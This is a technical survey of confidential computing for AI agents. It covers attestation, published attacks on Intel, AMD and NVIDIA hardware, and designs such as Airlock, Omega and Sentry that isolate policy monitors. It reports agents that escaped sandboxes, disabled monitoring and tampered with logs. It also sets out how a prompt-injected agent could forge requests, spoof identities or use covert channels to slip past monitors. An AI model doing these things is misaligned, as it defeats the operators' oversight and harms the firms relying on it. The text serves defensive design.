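*Bugs in the measured code.* If the agent's software has a bug that lets a crafted invoice take control of it, the measurement m stays the same after the takeover, because the hardware computed m when the program loaded. In a confidential VM, the same is true of bugs in the guest kernel and every library.

An agent may download a skill, a new system prompt or a different model after it starts, and the launch measurement doesn't cover these. Some platforms provide registers that software can extend while it runs. To record a new component, the hardware replaces the register's value r with Hash(r, Hash(component)). No one can set the register back, so a verifier with a list of the components can recompute the final value and detect an omission. This works only if trusted code measures each component before using it. According to Wilde and colleagues, TDX reports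 five measurement registers, four of which software can update at run time. SGX and SEV-SNP report a single measurement.

Recording a component is useful only if someone knows what it should be. The expected hash of a skill or a model can be known in advance, but not that of an invoice that arrives tomorrow. If that invoice contains a prompt injection, d commits to the malicious text just as it would to any other text.

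The TEE protects memory, but the agent's files sit on a disk that the host controls. Encryption and integrity checks stop the host from reading or forging a file, but not from restoring an old one, because it was valid when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent has a daily limit of $500, and by noon it has spent $450 and saved that total. The host restarts it with the disk as it was in the morning, when the total was zero. Attestation still succeeds because the measurement is correct and the nonce is fresh, and the agent can spend another $500, for a total of $950 in one day.

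Forough and colleagues consider such rollback especially serious for agents, whose memories, delegated tasks and logs depend on continuity. The usual remedy is a counter that can only go up. The agent saves the counter's value with each file and rejects any file whose value is out of date. The counter must be stored where the host cannot reset it, so whatever holds it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

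### AgenTEE

AgenTEE is a design for phones and other personal devices on which the agent, the model and the third-party applications come from different companies. Each component runs in its own Arm CCA realm. A realm starts from a public image, opens an encrypted connection to its owner and presents a signed attestation token. The owner sends its model weights, prompts or code only after checking the token. The realms verify each other before they connect, then exchange messages through shared memory that the device's operating system cannot read.

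This arrangement keeps the model company from reading the agent company's prompts, and keeps the device's operating system from reading either company's data. It assumes that users trust their own devices, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which are unintended leaks through signals such as timing. The realms also don't restrict what the agent may ask an application to do, so a verified agent could ask a verified banking application to make a foolish payment.

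Abdollahi and colleagues found that total response time rose by less than 5.15% compared with ordinary processes. In the worst case, a chatbot using a small model took a median of 98.25 seconds per query instead of 93.45. The model's own computation slowed by up to 6.57%. The total overhead was at most 2.52% compared with ordinary virtual machines.

These figures come from nine queries per setting, run on a prototype board because no CCA hardware was on sale. The test included only two realms, one for the agent and one for the model, so the overhead of adding third-party applications is unknown. It also ran without a GPU, which explains the very long response times and may hide overheads that would matter on a faster device.

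### Omega, a design for cloud agents

Omega, the system Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, puts many agents into one confidential VM and attaches an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. A separate confidential VM for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start and use far more memory.

To separate the agents, Omega uses privilege levels that AMD's hardware provides inside a confidential VM. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The software that manages storage, the GPU and the agents runs at the next level and includes a policy engine that checks each tool call. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and have no direct access to the network. The policy language can limit a tool's arguments and the number of calls, so the firm could allow five orders of at most $100 each. Its listed features don't include a running total of money, which the firm's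 actual rule would need.

Omega's attestation has two stages. First, the user verifies the platform and sets up an encrypted connection. The signed data includes the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the platform's public key. Then, for each task, Omega reports hashes of the input, the policy and the result, along with stored measurements of the agent and the model. Including the policy is a useful addition to the basic protocol because it lets the insurer see which rules were in force. Omega also numbers each saved memory and log entry with a trusted counter to detect rollback.

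Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that, if the hardware's own attestation works, a report that passes verification must come from a genuine Omega instance. The proof covers the exchange of messages, so it would hold even if the policy engine had a bug.

In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but the system can reuse most of these results. Attesting one task's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. On web tasks, each agent turn took 5% to 20% less time in Omega than with one confidential VM per agent. Omega was on average 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers.

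The prototype did not yet have the hardware privilege levels, and its performance tests also ran without the trusted start-up procedure. The response times exclude the time spent computing measurements. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% overhead. That may well be right, but nobody has yet tested whether the separation between the agents and the policy engine holds.

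### What confidential GPUs cost

Published overheads for running language models on confidential GPUs range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that in confidential mode the first token arrived 21.8% later with a 7-billion-parameter model and 27.8% later with a 30-billion-parameter model. Total output fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the gap by the lower output, measured in confidential mode. A secure start-up feature was off during the test, so these overheads are for a machine that was not fully locked down.

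Newer chips do not always do better. Yin and Wang, of Phala, measured a loss of 13% to 27% on NVIDIA's B300, although the chip did its arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Encryption adds a fixed delay to each transfer, and transfers that normally overlap with computation have to queue. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test, but most of their figures come from single runs.

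Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, report the smallest performance losses, about 1% to 3% on B200 GPUs with well-tuned software. Standard software lost 30% to 40% on the same hardware. They attribute much of that loss to a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends work to the GPU, which happened about 185 times per step in one test. Grouping the work into fewer submissions removes most of the delay. Performance still fell 10% to 13% when training a model on eight GPUs, because those GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

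Even with tuned software, the purchasing agent may not get the lowest overhead, because it reads long documents and often replies with a short tool call. In Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU tests, the overhead was about 14% for short replies and fell to a few percent as replies grew longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of similar single-H100 systems initially reserve 15% to 25% more capacity, then test with their own traffic.

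## How trusted hardware has been broken, and what then fails

The guarantees of a TEE depend on four assumptions: (1) the host learns nothing useful from the parts of the processor it shares with the TEE; (2) the host cannot exploit the memory chips outside the processor; (3) the firmware has no exploitable bugs; and (4) the manufacturer guards the master keys with which it certifies each chip. Researchers have broken the first three on Intel or AMD hardware, and customers cannot check the fourth.

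### Shared parts of the processor

Programs running on the same processor share its caches, prediction circuits and power supply, so one program can observe traces of another's work. The Foreshadow attack exploited speculative execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need them. Such attacks let other software on the same machine read protected memory, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Another attack, PlunderVolt, changed the processor's voltage through software to cause errors that leaked keys. Neither attack required special equipment, and manufacturers could patch both.

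Other side channels reveal patterns instead of contents. *TDXRay* (2026) examines what a host can still observe of a virtual machine under Intel TDX, and notes that most deployments leave such leaks out of their threat model. The host can trace which parts of memory the virtual machine uses, down to a single cache line, the small block that a processor fetches at once. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay*, classes these techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP too, and recommends code whose behaviour does not depend on secrets. An encryption library can be written that way, but rewriting a whole agent and its installed packages would be impractical.

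A host can also use shared circuits to interfere with a confidential VM. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes a flaw in five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. The host could alter the VM's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its current working data, and so run its own code inside the VM without reading the VM's memory. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025, six months before publication.

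### Memory outside the chip

A TEE's data leaves the processor whenever it goes to the memory chips. A person with physical access can attach an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, on that path. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used this access to watch the unencrypted addresses that a program requested (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

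The data itself travels encrypted, but server TEEs encrypt it deterministically. The ciphertext is c = E(k, a, x), where k is the key, a is the address and x is the data, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. If only a few values are possible, an observer who learns the ciphertext of each can read the data without the key.

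The ciphertext c also contains no record of when the processor wrote it, so the rollback described earlier for files on disk can happen in memory too. If the purchasing agent keeps the day's spending at address a, someone can restore the morning's ciphertext, E(k, a, 0), and the processor will read zero no matter how much the agent has spent since. The encryption lacks freshness, the guarantee that the processor always reads the latest value. To provide it, the processor would have to store and protect a version number for every block of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, which Intel gave up on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

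Other attacks make two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so that the processor guards one address while the attacker uses the other. BadRAM did this with a memory module that misreported its size at start-up. It usually required access to a small chip on the module, but Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that administrator rights were enough if the manufacturer had left that chip unlocked. Intel and AMD responded with fixes, but according to KU Leuven, where several of the researchers are based, the later Battering RAM attack gets around them. Its interposer creates the second address while the machine is running, after the start-up checks have passed.

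The table also draws on SecurityWeek for BadRAM, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | What the attacker obtained | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory | SecurityWeek |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | KU Leuven |
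| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | SecurityWeek |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM | Chuang and colleagues |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | A processor that accepts outdated memory as current | The Hacker News |

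These attacks generally also need control of the machine's software, which a cloud company already has. TEE.fail is quick enough to carry out during a maintenance visit. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives a time of three minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15.

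### Why the vendors exclude physical access

Intel assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. It says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It took the same position on TEE.fail, and according to Chuang and colleagues it has said that no update to microcode, the low-level program inside a processor, can change the encryption in existing chips. Some recent Xeon processors have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) state that the company plans no mitigation for either kind of attack.

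The vendors' threat model covers an administrator who snoops through software, but not a cloud company that sends a technician with an interposer. Vendors sell these chips for data centres and expect the operator to guard the building. Protecting a terabyte of memory against replay would also take enough space and time for customers to notice. But many customers buy TEEs so that they need not trust the operator. In the purchasing agent's case, the cloud company controls both the building and the hypervisor.

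### Bugs in the firmware

Firmware attacks matter more to the firm in one respect, because the host can carry them out without touching the machine. AMD designed its attestation keys to survive such bugs. Each chip holds a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, and computes a chain of further seeds from it with a one-way hash function H:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version v receives a signing key derived from the seed sᵥ. The firmware can compute the seeds of older versions but not newer ones. Someone who breaks version 5 can therefore forge reports for version 5 and below, but a verifier that requires version 6 is safe from these forgeries.

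In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They needed only software and the control that a cloud company has over the host and its firmware. An attacker with the root seed can derive every seed in the chain, and can therefore forge reports with any version number, including that of an update AMD has not yet written. Installing the latest firmware does not help, because its key comes from the same root. AMD published a security brief on the first of the two flaws after an embargo that ran to May 12, 2026. The fixes Shen and Qin propose are largely changes to the chip's circuits and to start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture.

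Other attacks can be fixed with an update. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected traffic inside an AMD processor so that its security coprocessor set up the protection wrongly. They could then read and write a confidential VM's memory and forge its reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack needed no physical access and succeeded every time. AMD has since issued updates with higher version numbers, according to Shen and Qin, and a verifier can refuse machines that lack them.

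Updates can take months to arrive. In November 2026 The Hacker News reported two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall. Both let a host read a confidential VM's memory, and Mior also lets it alter the memory and forge the attestation report. AMD dated its own fixes August 12, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A firm that insists on an updated version cannot use the machine until its cloud company can install it.

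Shen and Qin describe work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who found that the launch measurement omits certain tables in which the host describes its hardware. The guest kernel executes code from these tables, so a host can run its own code inside a VM that still produces a genuine report.

Most of the recent firmware results concern AMD. This is only weak evidence that Intel's firmware is safer, because AMD published part of its firmware in 2023 and researchers then found further flaws in it.

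### The vendor's own keys

A verifier accepts an attestation report because a chain of certificates links the chip's key to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without owning the chip. A dishonest employee of the vendor, or a government with power over it, could therefore forge reports without exploiting a bug.

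*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* goes further and suggests that vendors almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they ship, which a government could secretly demand. The essay calls this speculative. This is not the main worry for a firm that orders office supplies, but it matters a great deal when governments are among the parties that distrust each other.

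### Leaked memory and leaked attestation keys

Leaked memory exposes what one machine held at the time, which for the firm means the invoices the agent was reading and any keys stored beside them. The firm can replace the keys, and agents on other machines are unaffected unless they share a secret with that machine. In Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, every validator held the same master key to the whole network's private data, so Chuang and colleagues could obtain it by breaking into one enclave.

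Anyone who holds a leaked attestation key can sign false statements about any computer, not just the one the key came from, and remote verifiers will accept them until somebody revokes the key.

Suppose a dishonest host has such a key and runs the purchasing agent on an ordinary machine. The firm asks for a report before it releases the key to its invoices. The host returns one that contains the expected measurement m, the firm's fresh nonce and the hash of a public key that the host generated. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to Intel and the firmware appears up to date, so every check passes even though the code never ran in a TEE. The firm encrypts the invoice key with that public key, so the host can decrypt it and read every invoice.

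The firm may never notice, because the agent can go on placing sensible orders. Its insurer may not notice either, because the host can sign a report that links an order to an invoice the agent never read, or alter the agent's program while still reporting the old measurement. A software supplier that releases its proprietary code only to attested machines would also hand that code to the host. Reproducible builds don't prevent this, because m is the correct value for the published program, but that program isn't what the machine is running. As Forough and colleagues note, verifiers also use attestation to decide whether to authorise tools or accept another agent's results, and a forged report would pass those checks too.

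Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest, and used it to sign their own attestation reports. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer, and ran a language model application without TEE protection.

### Guarded buildings and proof of location

The simplest response is to use machines in a well-guarded data centre. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve enough people that one might expose it. These protections are a real obstacle to a stranger or a lone technician, but they don't stop the software attacks on AMD's firmware, and the firm must still trust the cloud company to police itself.

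The firm also has to know that its agent is in that building. A TDX report from Google's ordinary confidential VMs shows that the Intel hardware is genuine but includes no statement from Google that it controls the machine, so a server in an attacker's basement could produce the same report. Microsoft and Amazon do sign such statements for their machines. Intel has specified a way for any operator to endorse particular processors, but according to the essay, the tools for it have not shipped. Proof of Cloud, a separate project, relies on human witnesses to confirm which provider holds a machine, and its public register cannot yet be searched.

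These endorsements help against a key stolen from an unknown server, because the firm would accept only processors on the list. They fail if an attacker steals a listed processor's key, which could happen through a software attack inside the data centre. An endorsement also covers only who holds a machine, so it cannot show that nobody has opened it.

Vetting operators has become the main defence. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the test used a laboratory instance and that the attack did not apply to the production system. Flashbots may be right, but the production system admits only approved operators. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so.

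### Revocation

If the vendor learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject the forged reports. But the leak may go unnoticed, because the attacker has no reason to disclose it and a forged report looks like any other. Verifiers may also fail to check for revocation, which Gloria Z lists among the weaknesses an attacker would probably try first.

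Recovery from a stolen key depends on how it was stolen. If the cause was an ordinary firmware bug, an update gives the chip a new key that the thief cannot compute. If a Milan processor's root seed has leaked, the thief can compute the new key too, so the verifier has to reject that chip altogether. After a physical attack, the vendor could issue new keys, but the same interposer could extract them again.

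Revoking a certificate does not recover data that has already leaked. If the firm sent its invoice key to a fake TEE in March and Intel revokes the certificate in June, the host still has three months of invoices. The firm has to change every secret it released because it trusted that attestation. It can limit the damage in advance by using a new invoice key each week and releasing only the invoices the agent needs.

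### Two vendors' hardware

The firm could run the agent on both an Intel and an AMD machine and place an order only if the two agree. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines to get a false order through. But both machines read the invoices, so compromising either one is enough to leak them. If each had an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of a false order getting through would fall to 0.25%, while the chance of a leak would rise to 9.75%. Language models may also give different answers on different hardware, which complicates the comparison.

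The chances are not independent, though. TEE.fail and DDRop work against both vendors because both made the same compromise over memory encryption. Two machines in one building also share the same guards and technicians. Using two operators as well as two vendors would protect integrity better, but every extra operator that handles the invoices is another place they can leak from. Cryptographers can split a computation so that no single machine sees the data, but this makes it considerably slower and uses considerably more network traffic.

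Two signatures on one system are weaker still if nothing ties them together. A machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU already needs reports from both vendors, and Chuang and colleagues passed both checks with one stolen key and a genuine GPU report from another machine.

### Hardware that outsiders can inspect

Gloria Z assessed whether TEEs could be used to verify an international agreement on AI. The party under inspection would own the chips, so it could take its time opening them, and it might have influence over the vendor. Gloria Z finds current TEEs unacceptably vulnerable in that setting, but thinks most of the flaws could be fixed through years of hostile testing and more open designs. The hardest problem is that outsiders cannot inspect how vendors make chips and handle keys. Projects such as OpenTitan publish chip designs, but the factories remain opaque. The assessment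 came from a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, and does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

That optimism seems reasonable for future hardware, but it is little help to a firm choosing a server now, because neither Intel nor AMD will fix the weakness that physical attackers exploit.

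The assessment also describes a gap that would remain even if the hardware were perfect. An attestation covers one virtual machine, and the same computer can run another that nobody attests. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, unattested machines using 1% of the capacity would complete 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. Likewise, the purchasing firm could show its insurer a compliant agent while running a second one, with no spending limit, on the same computer.

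### Relying on the TEE only for privacy

The firm can limit its losses if the TEE is broken by using it to hide invoices from the host and enforcing the spending rule elsewhere. If the small ordering service described earlier runs on the firm's own premises and alone holds the ordering key, a forged attestation does not let the host spend more than $500 a day. Optimistic TEE rollups apply a similar idea to computation by letting others challenge an attested result.

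This works because other parties can check for integrity failures. The ordering service can reject an order for $900 no matter who signed the report behind it, and a second party can recompute a total. But once the host has read an invoice, the disclosure can't be undone. For privacy, the firm still depends on the hardware and the people with access to it, so it may be better to keep the most sensitive records off rented machines.

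## Keeping the policy checker out of the agent's reach

A TEE doesn't restrict the agent inside it, so the firm still needs a reference monitor. The monitor must run somewhere the agent cannot take over. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent sandbox escapes found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to hide what they had done.

Suppose an attacker has used a malicious invoice to hijack the purchasing agent, and the agent has escaped its sandbox and taken control of the kernel it runs on. What else the agent controls depends on where the firm put the monitor.

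### Three placements

The monitor can run on the host beside the agent, in the same confidential VM as the agent, or in a separate confidential VM. If the monitor runs on the host, it also matters whether the agent has its own kernel.

| Where the monitor runs | What the agent controls after taking over its kernel | What a dishonest host operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the host, with the agent in a container | The monitor, the keys and the log, because they all depend on one kernel | Read and change everything |
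| On the host, with the agent in a virtual machine | The inside of its virtual machine | Read and change everything |
| In the same confidential VM as the agent | The monitor, the keys and the log | Stop or delay the agent |
| In a separate confidential VM | The inside of its own VM | Stop or delay the agent |

The last two rows assume that the TEE works as designed. Even then, putting the monitor and the agent in one confidential VM may leave a firm less safe from the agent than running the monitor on the host and the agent in an ordinary VM. In the ordinary setup, the hypervisor separates the two. Inside one confidential VM, only the kernel they share does, and that kernel is very large. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) puts the operating system in an Arm confidential VM at 26 million lines of code or more, compared with roughly half a million for the firmware beneath it.

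A separate confidential VM protects the monitor from both the agent and the host operator, but only if all data leaving the agent's VM must pass through the monitor. An ordinary confidential VM doesn't meet this condition, because it shares some memory with the host to use the disk and the network. A hijacked agent could leave invoices in that memory for a dishonest host to collect.

### Airlock's paired machines

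Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft described in November 2026, blocks this escape route by running OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, across two confidential VMs on Arm CCA. One VM holds the agent, its tools and the broker that intercepts its network calls. The other, called the Airlock VM, holds the supervisor, the policies, the real keys, the files and the log. Airlock treats everything in the agent's VM as hostile, including the kernel.

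The firmware that manages Arm's confidential VMs enforces the separation. Airlock relies on a method from *Sharing is caring* (2026), in which each VM gives the firmware a policy naming the VMs it may communicate with. The agent's VM names only the Airlock VM, identified by its measurement, and the Airlock VM names the agent's VM in the same way. The firmware confirms both measurements and checks that the two policies describe the same area of shared memory. It then gives both VMs access to that area, removes any memory the agent's VM was sharing with the host, and blocks any further sharing with the host. Once the firmware has accepted a policy, nobody can change it, even by taking over the agent's kernel.

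Attestation reports both the accepted policy and the measurement of the Airlock VM, so the insurer can check which monitor is running and that the agent's VM cannot share memory with anything else.

The host still supplies memory and processor time. The firmware checks each request the host makes about a confidential VM's resources and carries it out only if it preserves the isolation (*CAEC*, 2025). In Airlock, the firmware rather than the host also delivers the notifications that alert one VM to data waiting from the other. In a test, this cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

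### Files, network connections and keys

The agent's VM has no usable disk or network card of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for files and one for network sockets, and the Airlock VM serves both. Ordinary agents and tools can use these devices without modification.

The agent's entire file system sits in the Airlock VM, where a policy engine checks each request to open a file. OpenShell's Landlock rules still apply inside the agent's VM, but they depend on the agent's kernel. The policy engine's check runs outside that kernel and also covers the broker and every other process.

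The file check, however, relies on the agent's kernel to report which user account made each request, and the engine applies the rules for that account. An agent that controls the kernel can therefore claim to be the administrator. It would then apparently face only the built-in rules for administrator processes, not the narrower ones that the firm wrote for the agent. The firm can protect /payroll without relying on these rules by keeping it out of the directory that the Airlock VM shares. The file server is designed so that no request can reach anything outside that directory.

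The supervisor handles network traffic and placeholder keys as in ordinary OpenShell, but it runs inside the Airlock VM, which has its own network card. An agent that takes over its own kernel therefore no longer gets closer to the real keys. Even if it found another route to the network, it couldn't use the ordering key. To reduce the risk that a service includes a key in its reply, Abdollahi and colleagues suggest public-key credentials, which prove identity without sending the secret.

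The agent can still attack the Airlock VM through these two devices. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system, but the trusted computing base also includes the full Linux kernel that the Airlock VM runs. The agent can reach only a small part of that kernel, but by default the kernel processes messages from the agent's socket device, because this was faster than using an ordinary program. A bug in that code could let the agent take control of the monitor's kernel.

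### Following one purchase order

Suppose the agent reads a supplier's invoice and orders $300 worth of paper.

1. The agent opens /invoices/march.pdf. Its kernel puts the request into the shared memory. The policy engine finds a rule that allows the read, and the Airlock VM returns the file and records the access.
2. The agent sends the text to the model API, and the model replies with an order to place. This connection passes the same checks as the one to the ordering API.
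3. The agent tries to connect to the ordering API. The broker intercepts the call and passes it to the supervisor, which finds the destination in the network policy.
4. The Airlock VM sends a record of the connection to a ledger outside the machine. It opens the connection only after the ledger returns a signed receipt, which adds about a quarter of a second.
5. The agent sends its order with a placeholder where the key belongs. The supervisor checks the method, inserts the real key and forwards the order.
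6. The agent saves a summary in /reports. The Airlock VM checks that the agent may write there, stores the file and records the write.

An agent that controls its kernel can bypass the broker and forge any of these requests, but the supervisor checks forged requests like any others. The agent cannot connect to the supervisor and pose as the broker, because the supervisor opens all connections to the agent's VM and accepts none from it.

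An order for $900 would still go through, because Airlock keeps OpenShell's network rules. The firm still needs the small ordering service described earlier.

### The agent ledger

A log kept only on the agent's machine is of little use if an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM. Airlock's agent ledger therefore sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.

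The agent ledger records every policy it loads, every decision to allow or deny a file request, every connection the agent opens, and every connection or address lookup that leaves the Airlock VM. It combines repeated reads or writes of one open file into a single record. The records form a chain of hashes, as in a blockchain. By default, the ledger sends file records every two seconds without pausing file access. New HTTPS connections have to wait, because nobody can undo a connection after data has gone out. When the agent is idle, the ledger still writes a record every ten seconds so that an auditor can tell an idle agent from a stopped log.

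The chain begins with an attestation report from the Airlock VM. The report contains hashes of the log-signing key's certificate and an identifier for that start-up. Copying a genuine report to the top of a forged log would therefore fail, because the forged entries would be signed with a different key or carry a different start-up identifier. An attacker who takes over the Airlock VM and steals its key can add false entries from then on but can't rewrite earlier ones. They might suppress records of the last few seconds of file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests, but the record of every earlier HTTPS connection would already be outside the machine.

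The insurer could learn from this log that the agent connected to the ordering API under a particular policy, but not what it bought or how much it paid. A single connection can also carry several orders. Incoming network traffic isn't logged, so the insurer could see what a hijacked agent did but not which text hijacked it.

### The cost in time

Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock with OpenClaw as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. They chose 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a set of tests for personal agents, and ran each six times with Airlock and six times with OpenShell in a single confidential VM. The table gives mean times per task, without the agent ledger.

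| Part of the task | Single confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

The overall slowdown is small mainly because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. With a faster model, the extra local work would make up a larger share of the total time. The agent ledger added about 4%, bringing the mean to 95.0 seconds, or 11% more than the single VM.

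Chance strongly affects results from six runs. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The Airlock VM also used one of the three processor cores and a third of the memory, which may explain some of the slowdown in the other tasks.

Socket throughput fell by 51% to 70%. This matters for large downloads but little for purchase orders, since very short messages were slightly faster than before. Most file operations lost at most 14%. The worst file result was for a program that waits for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, as databases often do. Its throughput fell by 35%, and its median delay rose to 2.5 times the original.

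These figures are estimates because, as with the AgenTEE tests, no Arm CCA hardware was on sale. The researchers instead emulated the protected environment in software on a low-cost board without CCA. They expect real CCA hardware to reduce the overhead. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, so the tests don't show whether it did the tasks equally well in both settings. Both settings used confidential VMs, so the 7% excludes the overhead of moving to a confidential VM. The benchmarks measured only speed, so the case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design.

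### What Airlock excludes

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, any failure of Arm's hardware or firmware, and denial of service. New HTTPS connections wait for the ledger, so a ledger outage would stop the agent from opening any.

Airlock also doesn't cover misuse of permitted services, so a hijacked agent can still waste the daily budget or leak data through its orders. It doesn't hide invoices from the model API's provider either. If the firm ran a model on its own machine, it would need separate protection for a discrete GPU, because Arm CCA alone covers only work on the main processor, according to Forough and colleagues.

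Some covert channels remain. The agent's VM still hands control to the host when it reads certain virtual device settings, and an agent working with a dishonest host could encode data in the timing of those reads. The agent could also signal through processor caches or other shared resources.

Airlock doesn't by itself prevent the disk rollback described earlier. Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding ShieldFS, which encrypts the disk and registers each new state with an outside service so it can detect when someone opens an old copy. This cut the speed of large reads on their board from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, because the board's processor lacks encryption instructions. They expect a far smaller loss on current Arm chips.

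### Privilege levels inside one confidential VM

A firm can also keep the monitor and the agent in one confidential VM without letting the agent's kernel control both. AMD's SEV-SNP divides a confidential VM into privilege levels. Software at a higher level can restrict which memory a lower level may use, and the processor enforces the restriction. If the monitor runs at a higher level than the agent's kernel, an agent that takes over that kernel doesn't gain control of the monitor or access to the keys or the log.

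Omega, the design for cloud agents described earlier, takes this approach. Hecate, a 2022 design that Abdollahi and colleagues also cite, places a small trusted hypervisor inside the confidential VM and runs an unmodified operating system beneath it. Hecate can already enforce firewall rules and check the integrity of the operating system's kernel. Intel's TD partitioning similarly allows several virtual machines inside one TDX machine, with a trusted manager above them.

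This approach may be easier to adopt than Airlock, because SEV-SNP and TDX machines are already on the market. A version of Airlock for Intel would need changes to the TDX Module that only Intel can make, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect a version for AMD to be even harder. They suggest nested virtual machines as an alternative on both.

The trusted layer inside the VM must then do what the firmware does in Airlock. It must control all memory and every device through which the agent's kernel could reach the host, or the agent can bypass the monitor. It should also be small enough to analyse. VeriSMo, a security module for SEV-SNP, shows that researchers can formally verify at least part of such a layer, though a complete monitor would also need code to read web requests. Privilege levels offer no protection if the confidential VM fails, as it did under the FABRICKED attack, because the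 monitor runs inside it too.

### NVIDIA Sentry

Sentry moves the monitor off the server's main processor and onto NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor and memory. The agent runs under OpenShell on the main processor, and the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. Even if the agent took over its own kernel and the host's, its requests to the model would still have to pass through the DPU.

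*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two main parts. One is a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the firm's rules. The other scans the memory of the agent's container or small virtual machine for signs of tampering. AI models can also classify the agent's messages to detect a change in its behaviour. These classifiers add some protection against attacks the rules don't cover, but they can make mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for a rule that always blocks a forbidden destination.

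How much Sentry can control depends on the wiring. NVIDIA states that the DPU in its Rubin servers controls all network traffic to and from the machine. WWT, a company that installs such systems, notes two exceptions. Traffic between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections does not cross a DPU, and traffic over InfiniBand, a network used mainly for training, does not pass through BlueField-4 directly. These exceptions matter little for a purchasing agent on an ordinary network but could matter for an agent that can run its own code on a training cluster. Reads from a disk inside the server may also bypass the DPU, so OpenShell still has to enforce its file rules.

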